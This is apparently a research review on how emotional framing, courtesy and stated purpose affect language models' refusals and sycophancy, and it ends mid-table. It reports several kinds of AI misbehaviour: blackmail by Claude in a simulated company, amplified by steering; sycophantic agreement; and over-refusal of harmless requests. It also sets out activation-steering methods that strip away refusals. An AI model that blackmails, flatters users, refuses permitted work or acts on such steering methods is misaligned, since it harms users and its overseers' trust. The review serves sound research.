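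A group of 32 internal features related to refusal had more influence. Pushing Qwen's activations along a direction built from them raised its refusals to 12.50%. Miao and colleagues' proposed correction, EmoRSS, estimates the average change distress causes in these features and subtracts a multiple of it while the model processes the prompt. EmoRSS lowered refusals of distressed harmless requests to 7.29% on both models. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero on Llama and rose to 2.08% on Qwen.

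That result doesn't show that the shift caused the extra refusals, because the researchers subtracted 20 times the estimated shift on Llama and 10 times on Qwen. Subtracting it just once lowered Qwen's refusals from 22.92% to 18.75%, which reversed about a quarter of the rise that came with distress. On Llama, the 20-fold subtraction also cut refusals of calm requests from 18.23% to 4.17%, so it reduces over-refusal in general on that model.

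### Pleasantness and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to intense. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for these scales inside Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models.

The researchers started with about 211,000 texts labeled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the matching texts and subtracted the average for neutral texts to get an emotion vector. They then asked the model to rate each emotion's name for valence and arousal from −1 to 1. Llama, for example, rated anger −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and gratitude 0.78 and 0.42. They used regression to find the two directions along which the emotion vectors best matched these ratings. Plotted on these axes, the emotions form a rough circle, as they do in a well-known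 psychological model.

The valence axis is better established than the arousal axis. The researchers placed 44,728 English words on both axes, and the words' positions correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends more on context, which single words lack. The arousal axis still has some validity, since pushing the model along it made its writing more intense.

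Arousal had the clearer effect on refusals. This table gives Llama's results on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The last column is the probability that the reply begins with a word typical of refusals, such as "I" or "sorry".

| Push along the arousal axis | Refusal rate | Probability of a refusal word first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| −0.10 | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| None | 86.5% | 89.6% |
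| +0.10 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 65.4% |

Stronger pushes had larger effects, but they also garbled much of the output. Pushes in random directions did almost nothing.

The same axis affected sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to choose the opinion the user has stated. On a set of political questions, Llama agreed with the user 78% of the time. Pushing the model along the axis by −0.30 lowered this to 61%, and pushing it by +0.30 raised it to 84%. Valence also affected both behaviours, but less consistently. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, lower valence raised refusals from 8% to 55%, and higher valence cut them to 2%.

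*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) similarly found that lowering valence reduced its measure of safety risk by up to 52.7%, and that lowering arousal reduced it by 21.7%.

Sun and colleagues propose that emotion affects refusals through vocabulary. Inside the model, words typical of refusals lie toward the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the plane, and words that begin helpful answers lie toward the pleasant side. Pushing the model toward unpleasantness would then make "sorry" and "can't" more likely, and once a reply begins with "I can't", the rest of the refusal usually follows. To test this, they stopped the model from updating its scores for 21 of these words after the first word of a reply. Llama's refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while doing the same to 21 random words did not change the rate.

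This account requires only that certain words tend to occur together, without any role for face or sympathy. But the wording of refusals can't be the only thing that controls them. Another research team had used a different method to find a refusal direction, which Sun and colleagues found was nearly at right angles to the emotion plane (86.5°). Pushing against that direction cut refusals on HarmBench to 2.0%, far below any rate in the table.

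### What the two axes predict

Distress is both unpleasant and intense. Its low valence should increase refusals, while its high arousal should reduce them. Qwen's replies to distressed users would fit if valence outweighed arousal, but the two axes alone don't predict which effect is stronger.

Sun and colleagues put negative phrases before requests, which shifted the model toward low valence and low arousal. The phrase with the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. This doesn't settle how a user's distress affects compliance, because phrases such as "Your friend Bob is sick" give the model bad news about its own supposed life, which is very different from a user saying "I'm frightened". The test also lacked a matched neutral control, such as "Your friend Bob is at work".

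Adding whole emotion vectors to Llama raised refusals for all six emotions tested. At the same strength as the largest push in the table, joy raised refusals on HarmBench from 86.5% to 95.5%, excitement to 93.8%, and sadness to 98.5%. The increases for joy and excitement are puzzling because these emotions are pleasant and intense, which should have reduced refusals.

One possible reason is that the axes describe only how emotions differ from each other. The researchers subtracted the average emotion vector before looking for the axes, which removed whatever all emotions share that neutral text lacks. If that shared part makes refusal more likely, any strong emotion could do so, even a pleasant one.

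This makes it hard to predict the effect of tenderness or gratitude, which are at least as important to the popular belief as distress. Gratitude is on the pleasant, fairly intense side of the plane, where the axes predict fewer refusals, but so is joy. Miao and colleagues tested only distress, using 48 fixed pairs of statements unrelated to the requests. A user who explains that a recipe was their late grandmother's and thanks the model for helping gives a reason for the request as well as expressing emotion. Testing the effect of the emotion would require a calm version with the same reason, and separate versions for grief, affection and thanks.

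### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied emotion in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes how they found its emotion vectors. Claude wrote short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average for the other emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral dialogue.

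*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted vectors that represent emotions in Claude. Without adjustment, Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs in a simulated company. Strengthening the "desperate" vector and weakening the "calm" one raised this to 72%, and doing the reverse lowered it to zero. Emotion representations can therefore influence behaviour that has no obvious connection to emotional language.

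The blackmail result is weak evidence about the effect of touching stories, though. The researchers changed the activations directly, which a user can't do by writing a prompt. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Claude also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Claude might therefore represent a user's despair as the user's, with little effect on the vectors that apply to its own reply.

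Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" without claiming that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even this term goes too far, because fear in people narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no comparable reorganisation in Claude. They consider the vectors closer to learned meanings of emotion words.

Barenholtz tested how much of the evidence could come from word associations alone. He used older word vectors, which summarise which words each word tends to appear near in a large body of text. He averaged these vectors over each story from a replication with 12 emotions, ignoring word order. This method picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Stories about grief share words even when the word "grief" never appears.

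Ordinary text therefore contains enough information for a model to recognise many emotions without being told their names. For models to learn from that text to grant emotional requests, emotional wording would also have to predict whether requests are granted. Barenholtz acknowledges that word associations can't explain the blackmail result, because averaged word vectors have no behaviour to change. A more direct test would be to give Claude the same borderline request with and without a plea, record which speaker's emotion vectors change, and check whether the refusal rate changes with them.

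## Face-work in the way models decline

Refusing a request threatens the asker's face, so people have a reason to soften refusals. In the recordings of small favours, people who refused usually gave a reason and seldom said "no". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses politeness theory to classify how language models refuse.

Researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. Most prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals, and 68 came from real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.5 labelled the 3,200 replies. In a check of 100 replies, its labels for whether the model had complied matched the researchers' labels 95% of the time.

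The classification has three layers: what the reply delivers, the reason for any refusal, and how the model words the reply. The examples below are invented replies to a user who wants a glowing review of a café they have never visited.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **What the reply delivers** | | **Of all replies** |
| Full compliance | The whole review | 17% |
| Partial compliance | An opening line, with nothing about the food or service | 4% |
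| Refusal | No review | 77% |
| **Reason for refusing** | | **Of refusals** |
| None | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Inability | "I can't, because I know nothing about this café." | 1% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow me to write that." | 6% |
| Ethics | "I won't, because it would mislead other customers." | 70% |
| **Wording** | | **Of refusals** |
| Explicit | "I won't write that review." | 90% |
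| Implicit | "Reviews are more useful after a visit. Here's what to look out for." | 10% |

A safety filter blocked most of the remaining replies. The first layer ignores any announcement in the reply, so one that begins "I can't write that" and then supplies the review counts as full compliance.

### Who bears the cost

The reason given for a refusal also suggests who or what is responsible for it. Someone who says "I'm busy" or "I know nothing about this café" attributes the refusal to their own circumstances, so the asker has done nothing wrong and the refuser doesn't seem unwilling. Citing a policy also spares both sides, because it attributes the refusal to someone else's rules. An ethical objection criticises the request itself, which threatens the asker's positive face but makes the refuser seem principled.

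The 70% figure partly reflects the choice of harmful prompts, which aren't comparable to requests made at a dinner table. The models seem less tactful than people are there, but a person asked to help with a crime is also unlikely to say they're busy. When Jordan asked models for unflattering opinions about institutions, nearly all the refusals cited a lack of knowledge.

Models also differ in how they explain their refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own.

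Li and colleagues found little softening of other kinds. None of the models hedged, and only 3% of refusals gave an explanation before the "no". OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 apologised in 0–4%.

More often, models offered to help with something else (55% of refusals) or supplied a substitute, such as safety information (39%). These offers can make a refusal less unpleasant, but in politeness theory suggestions are also impositions, because they push the asker towards a different goal. Some refusals of violent or sexual requests expressed concern in a way that implied the user was mentally ill, which threatens face more than a plain "no" would.

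In Nahar, Lee and colleagues' *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies to factual questions. Some replies were correct, some were wrong, and in four of the five groups, some were refusals that said the system was unable to answer. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate.

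In one experiment, giving a reason for a refusal, such as conflicting information, made it more satisfying only when refusals were rare. Citing inability may spare the asker's face, but it still leaves them without an answer. The experiment included no ethical refusals, so it doesn't show whether people mind those more than refusals that cite inability.

### Protecting the user's self-image

Models do far more face-work when they give advice. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines "social sycophancy" as excessive preservation of the user's face. A model can preserve users' positive face by affirming them, or their negative face by avoiding any challenge to them.

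The researchers compared 11 models with people who had answered the same 3,027 requests for advice. GPT-4o labelled each answer 1 if it preserved face in a particular way and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average difference:

score = (1/N) × Σ (model's label − human's label)

A score of 0 means that the model preserved face as often as people did. The table gives the average rates behind the scores.

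| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The average gap is 47 percentage points. Some of it may come from the format, since a longer answer has more room for a sympathetic sentence and the labels don't adjust for length.

Another test used Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both people that they weren't at fault in 48% of the conflicts, compared with the 25% expected if each verdict were a coin flip. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

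General leniency would be enough to produce the 48%, even if the model didn't work out what each user wants to hear. A model that cleared 69% of writers at random would clear both sides about 48% of the time (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

Newer models also tend to side with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there was no trend over time.

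In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. They found that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

Models therefore seem to advise indirectly and refuse directly. The people in these studies did the opposite. Reddit users gave blunt advice, while people in the recordings declined by giving a reason instead of saying "no". The settings differ too much for a close comparison, but models don't appear to have copied one general habit of tact from human text.

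Face-work in a model's replies does not show that a user's face-work changes which requests the model grants. A shop assistant can be charming to every customer and still refuse refunds without a receipt. Testing for that effect requires varying the user's wording.

In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 300 relationship problems as a statement, a conditional, a question and an order. They then wrote a second version of each prompt that presented the user's position as correct. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered all 2,400 prompts and were then asked "Are you sure?"

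Grammatical form did not systematically affect how much the models preserved the user's face. Defending the user's position had a stronger effect, which grew after the follow-up question. As with the refund and insurance requests, what the user claimed seemed to matter more than how they phrased it.

The measurements are rough, however. Choi and colleagues relied on automated scores, which in some conditions differed from human scores by more than 50 percentage points. All the prompts were also requests for relationship advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals.

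### How soft refusals change the measured rate

Researchers disagree about how to count a reply that is neither a full answer nor a clear refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use "partial compliance" for a general reply that leaves out the useful details without saying so. They count it as a refusal and note that people use similar replies as a politeness tactic.

Li and colleagues use the same term only when a reply delivers a recognisable part of what the user wanted. If a reply gives general information in place of the requested content, they class it as a refusal with a substitute. Partial answers received a middle rating in the persuasion trials on restricted requests, but the trials' headline compliance rate seems to include them.

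For *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues sent 141 prompts about biological research to 19 models, five times each, and sorted the replies into five classes.

| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| Indirect refusal | 1.1% |
| No usable reply | 1.3% |
| Partial compliance | 15.8% |
| Full compliance | 52.8% |

Counting only direct and indirect refusals gives a refusal rate of 30.2%. Adding partial compliance and unusable replies raises it to 47.3%. Both rates come from the same replies, and the 17-point difference between them is slightly larger than the 16-point average gain from persuasion in the Wharton study.

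Refusal rates also depend on whether conversations or topics are counted. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations in which it was asked directly for an opinion, but it refused all three simulated users on only 7.9% of topics. When users argued for a position instead of asking for the model's opinion, every model's refusal rate fell to 1% or less. That drop may be weak evidence about the effect of persuasion, because a model can respond to an argument without stating an opinion of its own.

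A fixed counting rule can still mislead if framing changes how a model refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courtesy makes a model's refusals gentler but has no effect on what it provides:

| Replies out of 100 | Blunt prompt | Courteous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Requested content | 40 | 40 |
| Friendly but vague, with nothing usable | 10 | 30 |
| Outright refusal | 50 | 30 |

A researcher who counts outright refusals would report that courtesy lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 30%. A researcher who checks whether replies contain the requested content would find 40% compliance in both cases, because vague replies take the place of the missing refusals. If the scorer mistakes those vague replies for answers, compliance appears to rise from 50% to 70%.

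Something similar may have happened in the experiment on distressed users, where software that looked for refusal phrases missed many replies that offered sympathy without an answer.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Software that detected refusals by searching for "sorry" would have caught most refusals by the early 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost none by the models from early 2026. Developers also have a reason to soften refusals. In an experiment with 480 people, Zheng and colleagues found that partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. If developers trained models to reply that way, the rate of outright refusals could fall even if users got no more of what they asked for.

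Using a language model to score the replies doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of replies to safety-related prompts, then asked 11 models whether the original or the altered version was safer. The right answer was always a tie, because the two versions were otherwise identical.

Nine of the 11 judge models strongly favoured the version with the apology. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that version's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Command R preferred the version without the apology, and Command R Plus almost always called a tie. The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's replies then shifted its win rate by at most 15 points.

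These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and they rated safety rather than compliance. Still, a scorer with this bias could count an apologetic answer as a refusal. If courteous prompts elicit more apologies, this error would make courtesy look less effective than it is. Counting vague replies as answers would have the opposite effect. Researchers could check for the first error by adding an apology to a sample of the replies they collected and scoring them again.

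## Pretraining or post-training as the source of the effect

Framing can change whether a finished assistant refuses, but tests on finished assistants can't show which stage of training is responsible. At least four explanations fit some of the evidence:

- **Copying.** People in the pretraining text grant some kinds of requests more often than others, and the model reproduces the pattern.
- **Agreeableness.** Post-training rewards answers that people like, so the model learns to go along with what the user seems to want.
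- **Patchy refusal training.** Developers' examples of refusals cover some wordings better than others. A blunt request may resemble those examples more than a courteous or oddly formatted one does.
- **Inference.** The model uses the framing to estimate who is asking and why, and responds to the risk.

The "parahuman" account that Meincke and colleagues propose combines copying with agreeableness. The explanations make different predictions:

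| Explanation | Base model | Finished assistant | What should change the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Already favours the wording that succeeds in its training text | Keeps some of that preference | Different outcomes in the pretraining text |
| Agreeableness | Little effect | Also gives way on harmless matters, such as a disputed fact | Different rewards in post-training |
| Patchy refusal training | Little effect | Refuses less in any unfamiliar wording, even a rude one | Refusal examples in that wording |
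| Inference | Some effect, if the model can already make the inference | Responds to identity and purpose, and refuses more when the purpose is bad | Claims that no longer distinguish honest askers from others |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and a model could learn to make inferences about the person asking during either pretraining or post-training. If a model copies patterns in its training text, courtesy won't necessarily make it more compliant, since "please" may mostly appear in that text after someone has resisted a request.

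### Stated purpose and courtesy

In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models for misleading replies to 80 claims. Each reply had to use one of three tactics: pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, attacking the speaker, or changing the subject. The claims ranged from plain facts, such as Argentina's win in the 2022 World Cup, to falsehoods, such as a flat Earth. Each model received 15 prompts per claim, five times each, for 24,000 attempts in total.

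The 15 prompts fall into seven framings. These are the refusal rates, in percent, for the two models that often refused:

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named tactic | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| Coaching students to recognise manipulation | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| Declared wish to manipulate an opponent | 66.2 | 99.9 |
| Model chooses one of the three tactics | 0.8 | 1.3 |
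| No tactic named | 67.5 | 2.0 |
| No tactic named, political campaign | 72.0 | 90.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused at most 1.1% of the time in any framing, so the coaching purpose could hardly lower their refusal rates.

The claim itself mattered much less. Average refusal rates for individual claims ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%, a spread of 11 percentage points. These averages include two models that hardly ever refuse, so the spread for the other two is about 22 points, still far smaller than the 92-point difference between their average refusal rates for coaching and for a political campaign.

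Inference explains much of this, since a misleading argument is less likely to do harm in a lesson on manipulation than in a campaign. The coaching prompts also produced a different kind of answer, with each model naming the tactic next to the example in 89% to 99% of its replies. Naming the tactic helps a student but would expose the trick in a real debate.

The framings change several things at once, though. The coaching prompt supplies a purpose, but it also gives the model a role and asks for an example. Kanke reads the results as sensitivity to surface features of the request, which is closer to patchy refusal training. The prompts that let the model choose a tactic support that reading, because refusals fell to about 1% even though these prompts mention no good purpose. Claude most often chose a personal attack, the tactic it usually refused when a plain request named it, although it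 added disclaimers to most of its answers.

A better test would separate familiar warning words from the purpose they usually signal. One prompt could state a harmful purpose in unusual language. Another could use words such as "manipulate" in a harmless request, such as one from someone trying to understand how an advertisement misled them. A model that infers the user's purpose should refuse the first prompt more often than the second, while a model that responds to surface features should do the reverse.

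None of the 15 prompts varies courtesy, so *DeflectBench* is evidence about stated purpose, which can give a model information that "please" doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for a misleading argument, 900 for harmless reasons and 100 to manipulate someone. A stated purpose could help the model distinguish between the two groups.

| What the request contains | Harmless askers | Manipulators | Share who are manipulators |
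|---|---|---|---|
| A teaching purpose | 450 | 10 | 2% |
| No teaching purpose | 450 | 90 | 17% |
| "Please" | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| No "please" | 360 | 40 | 10% |

A stated teaching purpose is relevant to whether a model would be helping a manipulator, and "please" is not. But anyone can type a false purpose. If 80 of the 100 manipulators learned to mention teaching, manipulators would make up 15% of the people who mention it and 4% of those who don't, so treating the claim as reassuring would be a poor inference.

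### Refusals before post-training

Base models sometimes refuse harmful instructions, though many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless instructions. These figures are approximate because they come from software that looks for opening phrases such as "I cannot".

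Post-training therefore strengthens a behaviour that base models already have. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) similarly found that harmful prompts activate the internal refusal direction in both base and chat models.

However, the base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots. Two of the three, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, when web pages had begun to include its replies. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from older text and still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals tended to be short and blunt, while its chat version added long moral explanations. People can refuse bluntly too, so the LLaMA base model's refusals fit the idea that models copy people better than the other two models' chatbot-like refusals do.

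A follow-up comment on the post gives results for Pythia 12B, another base model trained on a documented corpus. The model refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when an introduction described the assistant as giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", though in many of these refusals it claimed confusion or inability.

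So framing can change refusals before any post-training. But this introduction described the assistant as polite, whereas in a courteous prompt the user is polite. The introduction also raised refusals instead of lowering them. Pythia may have been predicting how the assistant described there would respond. Another commenter suggests that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an assistant.

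*Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) varied the user's politeness with both the base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-70B. It measured how well the models performed tasks such as summarising, so whether courtesy affects a base model's refusals has not yet been tested directly.

### When models become agreeable

Research on sycophancy provides better evidence about agreeableness across training. Giving in to a user's opinion differs from granting a restricted request, but under the agreeableness explanation, both come from rewards for pleasing the user.

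Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, often followed by preference training on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by testing three small open models after each stage. The table shows how often, in percent, the models preserved the user's face on the ELEPHANT advice tests.

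| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference training. Emotional validation and indirect advice rose sharply with fine-tuning, while the base models already tended to accept the user's framing of a problem. Preference training could still have had an indirect effect, because stronger models that had been through it wrote many of the example conversations.

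By contrast, all three base models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than their fine-tuned versions did. SmolLM3's rate, for example, fell from 65.9% in the base model to 53.4% after fine-tuning. The explanation that post-training makes models more agreeable doesn't fit both results.

How much preference training appears to matter also depends on the test. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo 3 7B's correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training, which makes preference training look like the main cause. But it looks nearly irrelevant on the maths and medical questions that Yang and colleagues used, where the same two versions gave in 60.5% and 63.8% of the time.

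In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 lines of models through 741 saved versions. They showed each version a short moral scenario, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and then had the user disagree. They measured how much more likely the model was to change its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

For OLMo 3 7B, this measure rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of "mid-training", a late part of pretraining in which its developers added instruction data. For Apertus 8B, it stayed low until fine-tuning, then rose from 10 to 27 points. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in to users from its first available version. Most of the model lines gave in to users before post-training, which then raised the measure in some and lowered it in others, by a median change of 11 points.

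The OLMo result also makes the pretraining and post-training explanations harder to separate. Its base model became much more compliant before post-training officially began, but the change coincided with training on data that resemble post-training examples. A difference between two base models therefore may not come from what they learned from ordinary human text.

Post-training more clearly influenced which questions a model gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this for the final version of Tülu 3 8B, starting from its answers without pressure. Adding the same model's preference-stage version as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%. If requests work the same way, a general willingness to give in could come from pretraining, while post-training determines which wordings succeed.

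### Tracing behaviour to training data

Another approach is to search the training data for the responsible examples, but Blank and colleagues show why this can fail. Half of OLMo 3's preference data pairs an answer from Qwen3-32B, always marked as better, with one from Qwen3-0.6B, always marked as worse. A model trained on these pairs gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels but kept the same prompts and answers, the rate was 0.6%.

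The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and preference training teaches a model to move towards the better-marked source and away from the other. The researchers summarise the difference as:

ln(sycophancy rate of preferred source / sycophancy rate of rejected source)

The value here is ln(22.5), or about 3.1. Swapping the labels changes it to −3.1, and two equally sycophantic sources would give 0. Across a range of model pairs, this value accounted for 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became.

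Yet the data contain no obvious examples of the assistant giving in. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and the assistant doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a tracing method linked most strongly to sycophancy had little effect. The cause seems to be a slight difference spread over the whole dataset.

A model might learn to link courtesy with compliance from a faint pattern across many passages of its training text. It could therefore have learned the link there even if a corpus search finds few passages in which courtesy wins a favour. Finding such passages wouldn't prove that they caused the behaviour either.

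Yang and colleagues located a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly samples of training text activated it. In all three model families, the four datasets with the highest scores came from fine-tuning, while pretraining text had the lowest average. The high-scoring datasets contained many words like "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly reflect a warm tone. A high score also doesn't show that the text made the model agreeable.

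Maini and colleagues used a simpler phrase-counting tool, Infini-gram, to measure how often harmful phrases occur in a corpus. The same tool could count occurrences of "could you please", but not how often those requests succeeded.

Researchers can also add polite wording to training data and measure the effect. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (2025) describes an experiment on a Qwen model whose reasoning had not improved with polite prompts. After fine-tuning on 2,500 instructions that each included "Please", the model did better when test prompts included the word. Post-training can therefore make the quality of a model's answers sensitive to courtesy, but the experiment did not measure refusals.

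### Changing the pretraining text

The strongest evidence about pretraining comes from changing the text and training new models on it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They also rewrote less harmful pages to add context, wrote moral lessons, and tagged unsafe passages.

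The ordinary base model completed harmful prompts 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model from the altered text. After safety training, both rates were close to zero. The difference returned when the researchers trained the models further on harmless maths problems. At that point, the rates for different kinds of pretraining text were:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
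| Ordinary text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The refusal dialogues account for a drop of 8.5 points. Training on them can make a model refuse more, and the effect can persist even when a test immediately after safety training doesn't detect it. Simply removing unsafe text made the results worse, perhaps because the model had fewer examples of how to respond to it.

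*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adding reflections on safety to pretraining text. The rate of harmful completions by base models fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% with a variant of the method. The paper also found that the model from *Safety Pretraining* refused some harmless requests, including one for Shakespearean language about a trip to Japan, which it rejected as inappropriate. Refusals learned in pretraining can evidently spread to requests that merely sound unusual.

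In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied the training text about AI for larger models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were each trained on about 550 billion tokens. In two versions, roughly 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly. The researchers then described situations to the base models and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action.

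The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised this rate to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The documents about well-behaved AI also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, so the model had learned more than a set of answers.

All the models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples still did better, at 9%. But the model trained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. So a pattern from pretraining can survive post-training or be reversed by it.

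None of these experiments varies the outcomes of polite requests in the training text. Maini and colleagues added refusals without making them depend on how courteously someone asked, and Tice and colleagues varied stories about AI. The experiments show that models can copy patterns from training text, but not that they learn from human text to reward courtesy.

### Opposite effects in different models

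Jordan found that asking for less after a refusal made some model families more compliant and others less so. AI companies all train on broadly similar human text, including web pages, books and code, so if models simply copied how people respond to a smaller second request, the effect should usually have the same sign. The opposite signs are therefore indirect evidence that the effect comes from post-training, where companies' choices differ more.

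Experiments on open models show that post-training can have a large influence on sycophancy. Blank and colleagues produced sycophancy rates of 35% and 0.6% from the same starting model by swapping the training labels. Huang and Cai studied two official versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model. Post-training made the Instruct version less likely than the base to abandon its verdict, and the Think version more likely.

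Companies' pretraining corpora differ, and outsiders can't check by how much. Developers filter web pages, give some sources more weight, and add synthetic text. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had removed unsafe text and that Qwen2's had included instruction data in pretraining. Post-training data are often secret too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) notes that refusals vary widely between released models, but that undisclosed training data make the causes hard to separate.

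Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide stronger support for this reply in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied cognitive biases in two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, which ranges from −1 to 1, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50.

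They then fine-tuned each base model on the other's instruction data. If those data had caused the opposite signs, the signs should have switched, but most models kept the sign that went with their base. Across 32 biases, models with the same base also resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same grouping.

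Pretraining can therefore produce effects with opposite signs. But OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so their pretraining text may not explain all of the difference between them. The experiment swapped only instruction data, whereas commercial models usually also go through preference and safety training. Biases in reasoning may also be harder to change than refusals, which developers deliberately train.

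The difference between Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and its Opus and Sonnet models doesn't show whether the effect comes from pretraining or post-training, because a company can vary both the pretraining text and the post-training from model to model.

Each model in that experiment also continued from a different conversation, because its own refusal stayed in the conversation. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the large request by offering something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. Jordan found that these offers no longer predicted success after accounting for the type of request and whether the model had actually refused the large one.

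The reversal is good evidence that the effect is not simply copied from a shared body of human text, but weaker evidence that it comes from post-training. The reversal concerns the order of requests, so courtesy might work differently.

### A decisive experiment

A direct test would create the relation between courtesy and success instead of searching for it. Researchers could write a large set of exchanges in which people ask each other for ordinary favours, with a polite and a blunt version of every request. They would then build three corpora that differ only in which requests succeed:

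| Corpus | Polite requests granted | Blunt requests granted | All requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|
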